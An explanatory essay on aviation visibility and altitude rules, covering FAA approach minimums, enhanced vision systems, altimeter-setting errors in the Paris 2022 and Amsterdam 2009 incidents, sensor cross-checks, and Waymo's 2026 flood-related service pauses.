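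When a weather report gives two visibilities, charter flights may have to use the lower one. In July 2011, the FAA's lawyers told Eric Basile of SC Aviation that if a METAR gives a visibility of a quarter of a mile in the body and 1½ miles in the remarks, the lower value determines whether the approach may begin. They also quoted a 1989 interpretation that bars dispatching a flight if any combination of reports or forecasts shows weather below the minimum at the time of arrival.

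In Basile's example, the low value was in the body of the report, so the airline rule would have given the same result. If the quarter of a mile had been in the remarks and the 1½ miles in the body, a charter flight would still have to use the quarter of a mile, but the wording of section 121.655 would let an airline use the 1½ miles unless the remark was a runway reading. Software that extracts "the visibility" from a METAR would therefore need to apply different rules to charter and airline flights.

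Under some rules, the view from the aircraft can stand in for a missing visibility report but cannot overrule a bad one. Some on-demand charter flights may approach an airport that has no approved weather station, provided that their alternate airport has one. Under the Canadian take-off rule, the pilot's observation likewise counted only where official figures were lacking.

American airlines must generally follow the local minimums at foreign airports. Pilots often use the term "approach ban" for a rule that stops an approach because of reported visibility. Europe has its own approach ban, and its cut-off point may differ from the American one, which is the final approach fix, so an operator should program each limit from the current local text.

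### Decision height to touchdown

Section 91.175 sets three conditions for continuing an ordinary approach below decision height. The aircraft must be in a position to land with a normal descent and normal manoeuvres. Flight visibility must be at least the visibility prescribed for the approach. At least one item from a list, such as the approach lights, the threshold or the runway, must be "distinctly visible and identifiable to the pilot".

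The list includes the approach lights because the runway is often still out of sight at this point. On a typical 3-degree descent towards a point 1,000 feet beyond the threshold, an aircraft 200 feet up is about 2,800 feet from the threshold. A pilot who can see half a mile (2,640 feet) cannot yet see the threshold but should see the lights leading up to it. At 100 feet up, the aircraft is about 900 feet from the threshold. From there, the approach lights are not enough unless the pilot can also see the red bars that some lighting systems have near the runway.

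The list replaced looser wording that had allowed any marking identifiable with the end of the runway. Some pilots had taken this to include towers and smokestacks, which can be far from the runway's end. The FAA also explained that a glow of approach lights through fog does not qualify, because the pilot must be able to make out the lights themselves.

MacPherson (2010), writing for the FAA's chief counsel, told a pilot that he could descend below decision height with the runway in sight even if the reported runway visual range (RVR) was below the minimum, because flight visibility is "controlling". Her letter quotes *Administrator v. Davey*, a 1980 decision by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which hears appeals against FAA penalties. The Board held that the relevant visibility is the one measured from the cockpit, and that RVR values do not provide it.

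MacPherson infers rather quickly that the pilot, having the runway in sight, had determined the flight visibility. The 1981 rule treats these as separate conditions, and seeing one visual reference does not make up for inadequate flight visibility. When the same pilot wrote again in June 2012, the FAA's lawyers told him more explicitly that flight visibility must stay at or above the minimum all the way to landing, including on private flights, and that the pilot must fly a missed approach if it does not.

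Under the same principle, a pilot is not allowed to land if the view from the cockpit is below the minimum, even if the reported RVR is well above it. An airline flight therefore has to pass two tests, the report at the fix and the view from decision height down. This is close to the policy of following the more cautious reading, except that the tests come a few minutes apart. On a private flight, only the view from the aircraft determines whether it is allowed to land.

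### One runway and a report of 1,800 feet

Suppose an approach requires an RVR of 2,400 feet and the airport reports 1,800.

A private pilot may fly the approach anyway. At decision height, the pilot needs a flight visibility of half a mile (2,400 feet in the conversion table) and one of the listed references in sight. With both, the pilot may land despite the report.

If an approach requires 2,400 feet of visibility and the latest report gives less, an airline flight that has not reached the final approach fix may not continue past it, even if the crew can see the runway clearly from several miles out. The crew can hold until a new report gives at least 2,400 feet, or divert. A charter flight could not begin the approach with that report.

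An airline flight that passed the fix before the report arrived may continue, and from decision height it must meet the same test as the private flight. It could land while another aircraft from the same airline, three minutes behind, had to hold. Even if the first crew reported good visibility, the second would still have to hold, because a pilot's estimate isn't an official report.

The minimum can also depend on the captain's experience. A captain with fewer than 100 hours in command of that type of airliner must normally add half a mile to the visibility minimum. That raises it to 1 mile, or an RVR of 5,000 feet in the table, so this captain could not continue the approach past the fix even after the report improved to 2,400 feet.

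A legal landing with 1,800 feet reported does not mean that either reading was faulty. If 1,800 and 2,640 feet were measurements of the same quantity, the test statistic would be about 2.0, below the 3.84 threshold, using the error sizes assumed earlier for a fresh report from beside the runway. Ordinary measurement error could therefore explain the gap, even though 2,640 feet permits the landing and 1,800 would forbid it.

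### Visual flight

Under visual rules, the official report can prevent a landing even when the pilot can see well enough to land. Section 91.155 generally requires a ground visibility of at least 3 miles to land at an airport where controlled airspace reaches the surface. Section 91.157 lowers this to 1 mile with a special clearance. Under that section, the pilot can use flight visibility instead only if nobody reports ground visibility.

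The FAA (2012) applied both sections to a hypothetical airport with a 10,000-foot runway that is clear except for fog over the last 1,000 feet. The automated station, presumably in or near the fog, reports visibility of a quarter of a mile. A pilot flies over, reports unlimited visibility and asks to land on the clear part. The agency concluded that the pilot may not land and that air traffic control may not grant the special clearance, because the pilot's account cannot supersede the station's report.

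This result is odd because the same pilot, on a private instrument approach to the same runway, could land based on flight visibility. The visual rules probably differ because they also have to keep aircraft apart. Pilots flying by sight must see one another, and everyone near the airport can tell from the published ground visibility which rules are in force. That justifies some loss of flexibility, but the restriction has little benefit for a pilot with 9,000 feet of clear runway and no other aircraft nearby.

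An official report is less decisive when it is used to prove what the weather was in the past. In a case described in a court judgment on FindLaw, the FAA accused a pilot named Rolund of taking off from Visalia under visual rules in less than 3 miles of visibility. The official report was 28 minutes old at take-off, and witnesses disagreed about the weather. The NTSB treated the report as some evidence, but not conclusive evidence, and found that the FAA had not proved its case. The age of the report probably explains much of the difference from the fog-bank example, where nobody questioned that the station's figure was current.

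### Enhanced flight vision systems

An enhanced flight vision system (EFVS) gives the pilot a live image of the scene ahead from infrared, radar or similar sensors. The image appears on a head-up display (a transparent screen in the pilot's line of sight) or an equivalent display. Section 91.176 lets a trained pilot use the image in place of natural vision.

FAA's *Enhanced Flight Vision System Operations* (2022) describes two ways a pilot can use the system's image to land. In the first, the pilot relies on the image from decision height down to 100 feet above the touchdown zone, and must then also see the threshold or touchdown zone with the naked eye. In the second, the pilot can rely on the image through landing and rollout. In both, the enhanced flight visibility must meet the minimum for the approach. If the image fails or that visibility falls below the minimum before touchdown, the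 pilot should go around unless continuing would be safer.

When these systems first became legal to use in 2004, commercial operators could make little use of them in the worst weather. An airline flight still could not continue past the final approach fix if the reported visibility was below the minimum, so it never reached the stage where the image could replace natural vision. Since March 2018, a rule from the FAA (2016) has allowed authorised operators to continue past the fix with a reported visibility below the ordinary minimum. The same rule also permitted landings on the image alone.

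Reported visibility still sets a limit, though a lower one. FAA's *Enhanced Flight Vision Systems* (2022) explains that the operator receives "operational credit" for the part of the required visibility that the sensor image supplies. Forecast visibility must then meet the reduced minimum for dispatch, and reported visibility must meet it for the approach. Below decision height, enhanced flight visibility governs. Suppose the credit lowers the 2,400-foot minimum to 1,600 feet (an invented figure). The airline flight stopped at the fix by a report of 1,800 feet could then continue, but a report of 1,200 feet would still stop it, however clear the sensor image.

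This limit is kept partly because a sensor may perform well in one kind of weather and badly in another. The FAA allows landings on the image alone only at airports with weather reporting, because without a report it may be impossible to ensure that the visibility is within the range for which the system is suitable. The official measurement is therefore a check on the sensor's operating conditions. This check is useful even where the sensor has the better view, because when fog is too dense for an infrared camera, the image may also give no clear sign of what is missing.

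### Why authority passes to the aircraft

The view from the aircraft becomes better evidence as the aircraft nears the runway. At 130 knots, the descent from 200 feet to the runway takes about 17 seconds. An automated station's ten-minute average can't show changes over so short a time, and even a fresh RVR describes the air beside the runway, not along the sloping path down to it. The FAA noted in 1981 that a pilot's slant view could be "very much less" than the horizontal visibility at ground level. It found no practical ground instrument for measuring slant visibility, and pointed out that the pilot already had that information first-hand.

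Observers on the ground may also be looking in the wrong direction. In May 1979, a commuter aircraft crashed on approach to Rockland, Maine, killing 17 of the 18 people aboard. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation(s) A-80-22 and -23* (1980) records that aircraft on instrument approaches came in from the south, where the airport had no markers for measuring low visibility. An official figure from such an airport could be a poor guide to visibility along the aircraft's path.

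Some people who commented on the 1981 rule wanted the official report to be decisive all the way to landing. The FAA also objected that errors in measuring and reporting weather are common, so crews who could see well enough to land would have to fly unnecessary missed approaches and diversions. Holding an aircraft at the fix causes similar delay and extra fuel use, but the aircraft is higher and its crew has more time to decide what to do.

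These arguments justify letting the view from the cockpit rule out a landing. They are less convincing as reasons to let a pilot land based on that view despite poor reported visibility, since a pilot who has come this far has a strong motive to believe that the runway is visible enough.

### The risk of seeing what one hopes to see

The accident record partly supports this worry. The FAA cited an NTSB count of 259 airline accidents during approach and landing between 1964 and 1975, which accounted for 46% of all airline accident deaths. Excluding specially equipped low-visibility operations, 62 of these accidents happened with a reported ceiling below 1,200 feet and visibility under 3 miles. The causes and possible contributing factors included descending below decision height with inadequate visual cues, visual illusions, and failing to begin a missed approach. The FAA listed Rockland among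 later accidents that pointed to pilots' "inappropriate use of limited visual references", so the crash is evidence against relying on the view from the cockpit as well as on the ground observations. In a 1982 letter, the NTSB attributed 17 of 19 accidents in below-minimum weather to improper action by the pilot.

These figures don't show how often pilots continued in similar conditions and landed safely, so they can't be used to calculate the risk of a single approach. They do show that pilots don't always climb away, even when the law clearly requires it.

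Estimating the distance is itself difficult. In the Air Ontario case, two experienced pilots in the same cockpit estimated half a mile and about 1,600 feet, a difference of 65%. In the Aeronautical Charting Forum's *RVR Accuracy and Conflict With Flight Visibility* (1998), the Air Line Pilots Association called it an "absurd legal dilemma" that pilots had to judge flight visibility on approaches whose published minimum was an RVR, a different quantity. The union warned that on some approaches pilots at decision height would see only marginal traces of the approach lights and would tend to continue. It wanted the FAA either to explain how pilots should judge flight visibility or to drop the test where RVR was the minimum.

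The FAA kept the test and extended the conversion table, so a pilot on an approach with a 2,400-foot RVR minimum would look for half a mile of flight visibility. The forum closed the matter in 2004. The FAA's decision settled what visibility the pilot should look for, but not how to measure it from a moving cockpit.

In 1981, the FAA defended pilots' visibility estimates on the ground that weather observers also rely on judgement. It also argued that without the flight visibility test, a pilot could legally continue after seeing a single light, which would be worse. This is a good reason to keep the test, but it doesn't explain why only the pilot should apply it. If both the reported visibility and the pilot's view had to be good enough all the way to the runway, there would be more unnecessary missed approaches, but an overoptimistic pilot could no longer land against a bad report. The FAA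 did not rule this out. It promised to examine landings made with reported weather below the minimum, using evidence such as ground reports and other pilots' accounts, and to consider extending report-based limits to all operations if the safety record stayed poor.

### When no pilot is aboard

The definitions of flight visibility and enhanced flight visibility don't clearly cover software that makes the decision alone, and the listed references must be visible to "the pilot". If a remote pilot watches a video feed instead, it is unclear whether the distance visible on the screen is flight visibility, enhanced flight visibility or neither. The FAA does not accept an image on an ordinary head-down display as an EFVS, so a control-room monitor would probably need separate approval.

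A computer could solve part of the measurement problem. Runway lights have known positions, so software that recognises a light can calculate its distance, much as the Air Ontario first officer did by counting. The distance to the farthest recognised light would be a repeatable estimate of visibility. The computer would also leave a record, which would give a tribunal more evidence than conflicting memories.

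A human pilot judges what counts as "distinctly visible and identifiable", but software needs a threshold for how certain its recognition must be, and the rules don't specify one. A system that accepts a light at 90% confidence will land more often than one that requires 99.9%, but it will also mistake something else for the runway more often. The people who set the threshold may have an interest in completed landings, so the bias that critics worry about in pilots could return at the design stage.

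It is also unclear who or what would take over some of the pilot's discretion in an autonomous aircraft. A pilot may continue an EFVS approach after a failure if that is safer than going around, and may continue towards an unsuitable airport if there is no safer course. A regulator would have to decide whether software may make these exceptions or must refer them to a person on the ground, who might not have time to answer.

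Existing law allows some landings that don't depend on a view at decision height. Some Category III operations, which are meant for an RVR below 1,200 feet, have no decision height and use aircraft whose landing system can keep working after a failure. The operator's authorisation sets any landing minimums, and permission depends on approved equipment, procedures and training. In 1981 the FAA reported a good safety record for these very-low-visibility operations, although with a trained crew aboard. The Category III approach may be a better model for an aircraft without a pilot than the ordinary approach rule, since it doesn't require anyone to decide what a camera has "seen". Until a regulator adopts such a model, an operator can't assume that the 2010 letter, which let a pilot land despite the reported RVR, also allows a landing based on a camera's view.

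## What happens when the altitude source in use is wrong?

Rules about what a pilot must see at decision height protect an aircraft only if it measures its height correctly. Airliners measure height with two main instruments. A pressure altimeter converts outside air pressure into height above sea level, which requires a pressure setting from the ground. A radio altimeter sends a signal downwards and times its return to measure the height above the ground directly below, and needs no outside information.

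In May 2022, an airliner came within 6 ft of the ground near Paris after a controller gave its crew the wrong pressure setting. In February 2009, another crashed near Amsterdam after one of its radio altimeters gave a false reading. Both aircraft also had a correct height reading on board, but no system or procedure compared the two.

### A wrong pressure setting at Paris

QNH is the setting that makes a pressure altimeter show height above sea level. Air pressure falls with height, and the altimeter converts the difference between the QNH and the outside pressure into feet. If the QNH is too high, so is the altimeter reading, and the aircraft is lower than it appears. Near sea level, an error of 1 hectopascal (hPa) is worth about 28 ft:

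height error ≈ 28 ft × (QNH set − correct QNH)

A crew that sets 1011 hPa instead of 1001 is therefore about 280 ft too low.

BEA's *Serious incident to the Airbus A320 registered 9H-EMU* (2024), the final report of France's air accident investigators, describes how this happened on 23 May 2022 to an aircraft carrying 172 passengers from Stockholm to Paris Charles de Gaulle. The runway's instrument landing system (ILS), which guides aircraft down with radio beams, was out of service, so the crew flew a satellite approach. The satellites supplied only the horizontal guidance. The vertical guidance came from the pressure altimeter, so an error in the QNH would move the whole descent path up or down.

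Before the descent, both pilots listened to the airport's recorded information broadcast (ATIS), which gave a QNH of 1001. The approach controller then cleared them to 6,000 ft and gave a QNH of 1011. The co-pilot read it back, the captain set it, and the controller repeated it two minutes later. The controller told investigators that she might have confused the QNH with the flight's call sign, which ended in 4311.

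The official measurement was right, since the METAR and the broadcast both gave 1001 hPa. The controller relayed it incorrectly, which left the crew with two official figures. The captain said he tended to trust a controller's QNH because it was more recent than the broadcast. Preferring the latest information makes sense for fog, but QNH rarely changes by 10 hPa in so short a time.

The crew and the controller had other chances to notice the error. While the crew were on her frequency, the controller gave the correct QNH once in French and twice in English. She also gave 1011 to an easyJet crew and did not notice when they read back 1001.

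The table shows the end of the approach, with distances in nautical miles from the runway. It assumes an airport elevation of 395 ft above sea level, calculated from the crew's altimeter reading at a nominal 1,000 ft above the airport.

| Time (UTC) | Distance | Altimeter reading | Implied height above airport | Radio altimeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:40:49 | 3.1 | 1,395 ft | 1,000 ft | 837 ft |
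| 11:41:32 | 1.5 | 919 ft | 524 ft | 239 ft |
| 11:41:41 | 1.2 | 811 ft | 416 ft | 122 ft |
| 11:41:47 | 1.0 | 735 ft | 340 ft | 52 ft |
| 11:41:50 | 0.9 | 679 ft | 284 ft | 6 ft |

At 3.1 miles, the ground was lower than the airport, which hid more than 100 ft of the error. At 1.5 miles and closer, the two heights differed by 278 to 294 ft.

The aircraft was in heavy rain, the crew could not see the ground, and the tower staff had forgotten to switch on the approach lights. At 11:41:32, a ground system called the minimum safe altitude warning (MSAW) alerted the tower. Nine seconds later, the controller told the crew about a ground proximity alert and asked whether they were okay and could see the runway. The crew later said they did not hear him. By then, their altimeters showed them at decision height. They could not see the runway, so they climbed away.

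The rule requiring a view of the runway or its lights therefore prevented a crash, but only narrowly, because the decision height also depended on the wrong QNH. The published minimum was an altitude of 752 ft. The airline added 50 ft so that its crews would not sink below that minimum while starting a climb, and this margin probably saved the aircraft. Without it, the same manoeuvre would have started about 50 ft lower, and its lowest point would have been below ground level.

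During the climb, the tower controller gave the correct QNH, but the crew read back 1011 and the controller did not notice the error. The second approach followed the same low path. This time the ground alert came at 842 ft, and the controller passed it on four seconds later. The crew replied that they were "well established on path" and could see the runway. The captain corrected the path by eye from about 600 ft and landed. Apart from the missed approach, he thought the flight was uneventful until his chief pilot called two days later.

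### Why the cockpit checks missed it

The A320 has three altimeter systems, and an alert appears if the captain's and co-pilot's altitudes or settings differ. Both pilots had set the same wrong QNH, 1011, so their altimeters had the same error and agreed. Without independent information about the local pressure, the aircraft could not detect that both settings were wrong.

The co-pilot also checked the altitude against the distance to the runway at every mile, as the approach chart required, and found the aircraft on the correct slope each time. This check could not reveal the error either, because the flight software used the same altimeter to place the descent path. The 280 ft error affected both the path and the co-pilot's reading, so it cancelled out when he compared them. FlightGlobal quotes BEA's conclusion that the instruments "rather reinforced the crew's belief" that they were on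 the right path.

The radio altimeter did not depend on QNH. Its reading appeared on both pilots' main displays below 2,500 ft, and a synthetic voice announced selected heights. The pilots remembered only the announcements at 2,500 and 1,000 ft. Tests on the warning computers found no fault. When investigators replayed the flight in a simulator, qualified pilots sometimes missed or forgot announcements, even though their task was to check for them. The cockpit voice recording no longer existed, so investigators could not use it to determine what the crew had heard.

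Airbus told crews to include the radio altimeter in their regular instrument scan, but for this type of approach its procedures gave no reading to expect and no difference that should prompt a climb. A pilot in heavy rain had to notice the conflict unprompted. A computer could subtract one height from the other several times a second if it also had a terrain map to allow for ground above or below airport level.

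### Checking the setting itself

The simplest check is to compare the QNH with a second source before using it. At the time, neither Airbus's nor Boeing's standard procedures required this, although some airlines did. Software could do it by comparing the QNH the crew entered while preparing the approach with the one they later set on the altimeters.

Such a check needs a threshold, and BEA's report includes good data for choosing one. The French weather service, Météo-France, examined nearly 39 million METARs from about 3,700 airports in 2022. Over 30 minutes, the reported QNH did not change in 71% of cases, changed by at most 1 hPa in 99.77%, and by at most 4 hPa in 99.993%. About 2,700 reports showed a change of 5 hPa or more. Weather explained 8% of those, and the rest came from human error or failed sensors. A genuine change of at least 5 hPa therefore occurred about once in 180,000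 reports.

A warning at 5 hPa would have caught the Paris error with hardly any false alarms from the weather. It would miss an error of 4 hPa, or about 110 ft of altitude, and could also fail if both figures came from the same faulty source. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, searched its voluntary incident reports and found 54 about QNH. In 13% of them the airport's broadcast was wrong, and in 15% the broadcast and the controller gave different values.

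When two QNH values differ, a crew can usually identify the wrong one by asking the controller to confirm or reading the METAR. Until then, using the lower value reduces the risk of hitting the ground because it keeps the aircraft higher. It can also leave the aircraft too high to land normally, so it is only a temporary choice.

A written procedure may not be enough to catch a wrong altimeter setting. BEA's *Serious incident to the Bombardier CL-600-2E25 (CRJ-1000) registered F-HMLD* (2023) describes a regional jet's approach to Nantes in October 2021. The crew read back and set a QNH (the altimeter's pressure setting) of 1021 instead of 1002, and the controller did not correct them. Their airline required them to confirm the QNH with another source, but they didn't. The aircraft flew about 530 ft too low until a ground alert prompted the controller to contact the crew, who took almost 30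 seconds of radio exchanges to understand the mistake. An automatic comparison would not have depended on the crew remembering to make it.

### Where the errors come from

BEA's report also includes figures from DSAC, the French civil aviation safety directorate, which found 146 reports of wrong altimeter settings on approach from 2020 to 2022. In 36% of them the setting was wrong by exactly 10 hPa, usually because of one wrong digit, and in another 36% the crew had left the altimeter on the standard setting of 1013. In 38% nobody found the error in flight, and in a further 6% the crew found it only below the approach minimum.

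Crews caused 69% of the errors, most often by setting the wrong value after hearing and repeating the right one. Controllers contributed to 27% of the errors, but sent out a wrong value, as at Paris, in only 10% of them. A rule to distrust the controller's figure would therefore address a small part of the problem. Comparing the value set on the altimeter with an outside source would cover nearly all of it. The true number of errors is probably higher, because only one French airline was systematically searching its flight data for them.

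Most of these errors did not bring the aircraft too close to the ground. One reason is that an ILS fixes the descent path with radio beams, so a wrong QNH does not move it. ILS approaches accounted for 58% of the reported setting errors but only one of the eight cases that also involved a ground alert. Satellite approaches accounted for 13% of the errors and six of those eight cases. The numbers are small, and nobody knows how many approaches of each type there were, but the pattern fits how the systems work.

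BEA expects safety on approach in Europe to decline substantially by 2030 if airports replace ILS with satellite approaches that rely on air pressure for vertical guidance. It favours LPV approaches, in which satellites also provide the vertical guidance. QNH does not affect the descent path on an LPV approach, but pilots would still read their decision height from a pressure altimeter.

Larger errors have been fatal. In January 1995, the crew of a Learjet on a night medical flight to Masset, Canada, set the altimeter an inch of mercury (about 34 hPa) too high. The aircraft was about 950 ft too low and hit the water 8 nautical miles from the airport, killing all five people aboard.

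### Satellite height, terrain warnings and ground systems

Satellite-derived height does not depend on QNH. If it puts an aircraft 280 ft lower than the pressure altimeter does, the setting is a likely cause. Temperature complicates the comparison, because a pressure altimeter assumes a standard temperature and reads too low in warmer air. The air at Paris was 4 or 5 °C warmer than standard. This would have hidden about 60 ft of the error at 4,000 ft above the airport, but only about 15 ft of it at 1,000 ft. A check with a threshold of 150 ft would have worked at either height. (It would be less reliable where someone is interfering with satellite signals.)

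Honeywell, which makes terrain-warning computers, offers an optional function that warns pilots when their altimeter setting is wrong. According to FlightGlobal, Honeywell calculated that the function would have alerted the Nantes crew about 30 seconds after they descended through 5,000 ft, but it was not certified for their type of aircraft. Without the airport's ground alert, their first warning would probably have come from the ordinary terrain system at 110 ft.

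The ordinary terrain awareness and warning system (TAWS) compares the aircraft's position and height with a database of terrain and runways. Every landing brings an aircraft close to the ground, so designers suppress the warning near the runway. Honeywell estimated that protection for the A320 at Paris, which had software from 1998, ended 1.9 nautical miles from the runway threshold. The aircraft was still high enough to avoid an alert when it crossed that boundary. Triggering one would have required a QNH error of 23 hPa, or about 650 ft.

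Honeywell had reduced the unprotected zone in a 2003 version of its software. With satellite positioning, that version would have given an alert at 200 ft, 15 seconds before the lowest point. Systems from another manufacturer, ACSS, would have given one more than 20 seconds before that point. But about 1,600 Airbus and Boeing aircraft still in service had software as limited as that on the aircraft at Paris, and no rule required their operators to update it. Even the latest certification standard does not require an alert for an otherwise normal descent that is 280 ft too low.

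The ground alert at Paris had a similar limitation. MSAW projects an aircraft's path 34 seconds ahead and checks whether it comes within 300 ft of obstacles. To limit false alarms on final approach, the French version alerts only if the aircraft is also below a line that slopes at 2.85 degrees. The A320 was descending at 3 degrees, almost along that line. Small errors in the radar altitude, which comes in steps of 100 ft, could therefore determine when the alert sounded. This helps explain why it came at 239 ft on the first approach and 842 ft on the second, although the paths were nearly identical.

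The air navigation service had received newer MSAW settings in 2017 that would have produced the alert about 30 seconds sooner. It had not put them into operation because of technical problems and unwanted alerts during tests. After the incident, it introduced a version of them in April 2023 but restored the old settings by September because hot weather, low QNH and rounding caused many false alarms.

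Another type of ground system checks the altimeter setting directly. European rules require larger and faster aircraft to transmit the value set in the cockpit. Air traffic services in the United Kingdom and the Netherlands compare this value with the local QNH and alert the controller to a mismatch. No French tower or approach centre had such a system when the BEA published its report.

The table shows how long before the lowest point each check could have revealed the error at Paris. The first two rows assume a check as soon as the crew received or set the wrong QNH.

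| Check | Time before the lowest point |
|---|---|
| QNH against the airport's broadcast | About 9 minutes |
| Ground system that reads the aircraft's setting | About 9 minutes |
| Ground alert (MSAW) with the newer settings | About 49 seconds |
| ACSS terrain warning | More than 20 seconds |
| Ground alert (MSAW) as configured | 18 seconds |
| Honeywell terrain warning, 2003 or later, with satellite positioning | 15 seconds |
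| Honeywell terrain warning as fitted | No alert |

These times do not include the response. At Paris, half of the 18 seconds passed before the controller spoke to the crew. Checks on the setting have a large advantage because they can catch an error before it brings the aircraft near the ground. Terrain warnings are still necessary for errors unrelated to QNH, such as descending at the wrong place.

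FlightGlobal reports that after the incident, France's air navigation service told tower controllers to give the QNH more often on certain approaches and required a missed approach after any MSAW alert. A working paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, says France also changed its approach minima to make flights more resilient to QNH errors. A higher minimum helps even when nobody notices the wrong setting, as the extra 50 ft did at Paris, but it also causes more missed approaches in low cloud.

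### A faulty radio altimeter at Amsterdam

Turkish Airlines flight 1951, a Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul, crashed about 1.5 km short of the runway at Amsterdam Schiphol on 25 February 2009. Nine people died, including all three pilots, and 120 were injured. The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) traces the accident to a false height reading and the crew's failure to notice its effect on the aircraft's speed.

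The aircraft had two radio altimeters. During the approach, the left one gave a height of −8 ft while the right one was correct. The autothrottle, which controls engine power, used the left one and would switch to the right only if the left system detected an error in itself. The left system classed −8 ft as a valid reading, so the autothrottle kept using it.

In a normal landing, the autothrottle reduces power to a minimum just before touchdown, once the height is below 27 ft and the wing flaps are extended far enough. The flaps were already extended, and the false height met the other condition while the aircraft was still far above the ground, so the autothrottle cut the power. The autopilot used the correct height from the right radio altimeter and kept the aircraft on the descent path. As the speed fell, it kept raising the nose to maintain lift. The autopilot's correct reading helped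 to hide the problem because the aircraft stayed on its path while losing speed.

The crew had selected a speed of 144 knots. The aircraft slowed below that at 750 ft, and at 126 knots the frame of the airspeed display began to flash. The pilots were still working through the landing checklist. In poor visibility, their airline required them to abandon the approach if they had not completed the checklist by 1,000 ft. They did not react until a stall warning shook the controls at 460 ft.

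The first officer pushed the throttle levers forward, but the captain then took over, which probably interrupted him. The autothrottle was still on and pulled the levers back. The levers did not reach full power until nine seconds after the warning. By then the aircraft had stalled and, at about 350 ft, was too low to recover. The Board concluded that a correct and immediate response to the warning would have kept the aircraft flying. Flight Safety Foundation notes that air traffic control had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway, which added to the pressure on the crew.

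The autothrottle acted on the left radio altimeter alone, although the aircraft had other evidence of a problem. The two radio altimeters disagreed, which showed that something was wrong. A pressure altimeter could have shown which one was wrong, since it would have been off by hundreds of feet only if it had a fault too. The falling airspeed was also a sign that the power setting did not suit the stage of flight.

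James Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, states in *Case Study Turkish Airlines 1951* that the same aircraft had cut power in this way on two previous flights. Since 2004, a Boeing guide for maintenance crews and pilots had warned against using an autothrottle for an approach if its associated radio altimeter was not working before departure. After the crash, the Board asked whether the warning should also apply to failures in flight.

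Boeing objected that a checklist needs a failure the crew can readily identify, and this fault produced no alert. It also argued that switching off the autothrottle after one altimeter failed would be too restrictive, because the second altimeter was there as a backup. The first objection is reasonable, but it suggests that software should have compared the two altimeters, since a crew could not easily do so. The second holds only for failures that the equipment detects, and at Amsterdam the autothrottle never used the backup, even though it was working perfectly.

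The Boeing 737 MAX had a similar weakness, although the sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air instead of height. An automatic trim system called MCAS could push the nose down based on one such sensor. False readings contributed to crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, which killed 346 people. The aircraft had a second sensor, but the original system did not compare the two. The redesigned system does, and it disengages if they disagree.

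### Choosing a useful comparison

At Paris, at Amsterdam and in the 737 MAX crashes, a second reading on board differed from the wrong one by far more than normal error. The number of instruments mattered less than whether one fault could affect them all.

Whether a source is independent depends on the fault. Aircraft transmit their altitude to the ground using a fixed standard pressure setting, and ground computers apply the local QNH themselves. MSAW could therefore detect the A320's low path despite the wrong setting in the cockpit. It would have helped much less if the aircraft's pressure-sensing equipment had failed, because the ground would have received the wrong altitude too.

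*Citation's Erroneous Altitude Data Led to Near-collision* (AINonline, 2023) describes an incident in which controllers told the crew of a Cessna Citation that an Embraer 170 was 1,000 ft above them, when it was 665 ft below. No collision warning sounded on the ground or aboard the Embraer, because both warning systems, like the controllers, relied on false altitude data from the same faulty instrument on the Citation. Comparing QNH values would not have revealed the fault, but checking against a satellite-derived height probably would have.

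An autonomous aircraft can often act before it knows which reading is wrong, because one action is acceptable under both. If one altimeter shows 416 ft and another 122 ft, with no runway in sight, climbing away is safe whichever is correct. If one radio altimeter gives −8 ft and the other several hundred, the autothrottle can keep the power on until they agree. If the aircraft is in fact about to touch down, this may lengthen the landing or lead to a missed approach, but cutting the power too early can cause a stall. The same reasoning supports disengaging MCAS when sensors disagree, because the aircraft can fly without it.

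This approach causes some false stops, and too many of them can weaken the protection. In June 2015, a Nauru Airlines crew approached Kosrae, in Micronesia, at night with their altimeters on the wrong setting, which put the aircraft about 170 ft too low. Two "too low terrain" alerts sounded, and the crew ignored both because they believed the navigation system was inaccurate. They turned away only after losing sight of the runway. Software can follow every alert, but its designers still have to decide how large a disagreement should trigger one. The false alarms at Paris in 2023 show how hard it is to choose that limit close to a runway.

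## What happens when the official warning comes too late?

In the Paris and Amsterdam cases, the aircraft had a correct height reading that nobody compared with the wrong one. A driverless car may meet a sudden flood before the weather service has issued a warning, so it has no outside reading to compare with its own. This became a problem in 2026 for Waymo, a Google spinoff that runs driverless taxis. Its cars got stuck in floodwater in at least three American cities that year, and it repeatedly shut down its service because of rain.

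When the weather looks dangerous, Waymo can protect its fleet by putting fewer cars on the road, keeping them out of flood-prone areas or stopping service in a city. The company says it monitors forecasts, alerts and live conditions for this purpose, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). A car that still reaches a flooded street depends on its own sensors to recognise the water and on its software to respond.

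| Start of pause | Where | What prompted it | Return of service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2025 | San Francisco Bay Area | Official flash flood warning | Soon afterwards, with a flood watch still in force |
| 20 April 2026 | San Antonio | Flood swept a car away | Still paused on 22 May |
| 20 May 2026 | Atlanta | Cars stuck in floodwater | By the end of May |
| 22 May 2026 | Texas cities | Forecast of severe weather | No date given at the start |
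| 18 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Cars stuck on flooded streets | Next morning |
| 23 November 2026 | San Francisco Bay Area | Forecast storms and high tides | No date given at the start |

In KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*, Waymo attributes its Christmas Day 2025 pause to the "critical severity" of a flash flood warning that the National Weather Service issued early that morning. The warning was therefore enough to stop every Waymo taxi in the region. Waymo resumed service while a flood watch, which means only that flooding is possible, was still in effect until the next evening. But deferring to warnings doesn't help if flooding starts before a warning is issued.

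### A car that detected the water

In early April 2026, floodwater stranded an empty Waymo car in San Antonio. On 20 April, a flood carried another empty car into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (2026). Recovering the car took most of a day.

Waymo described the second incident in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator. On a road with a 40 mph limit, the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and drove on at reduced speed. This is the company's own account, but Waymo had little reason to invent such an admission in a legal filing.

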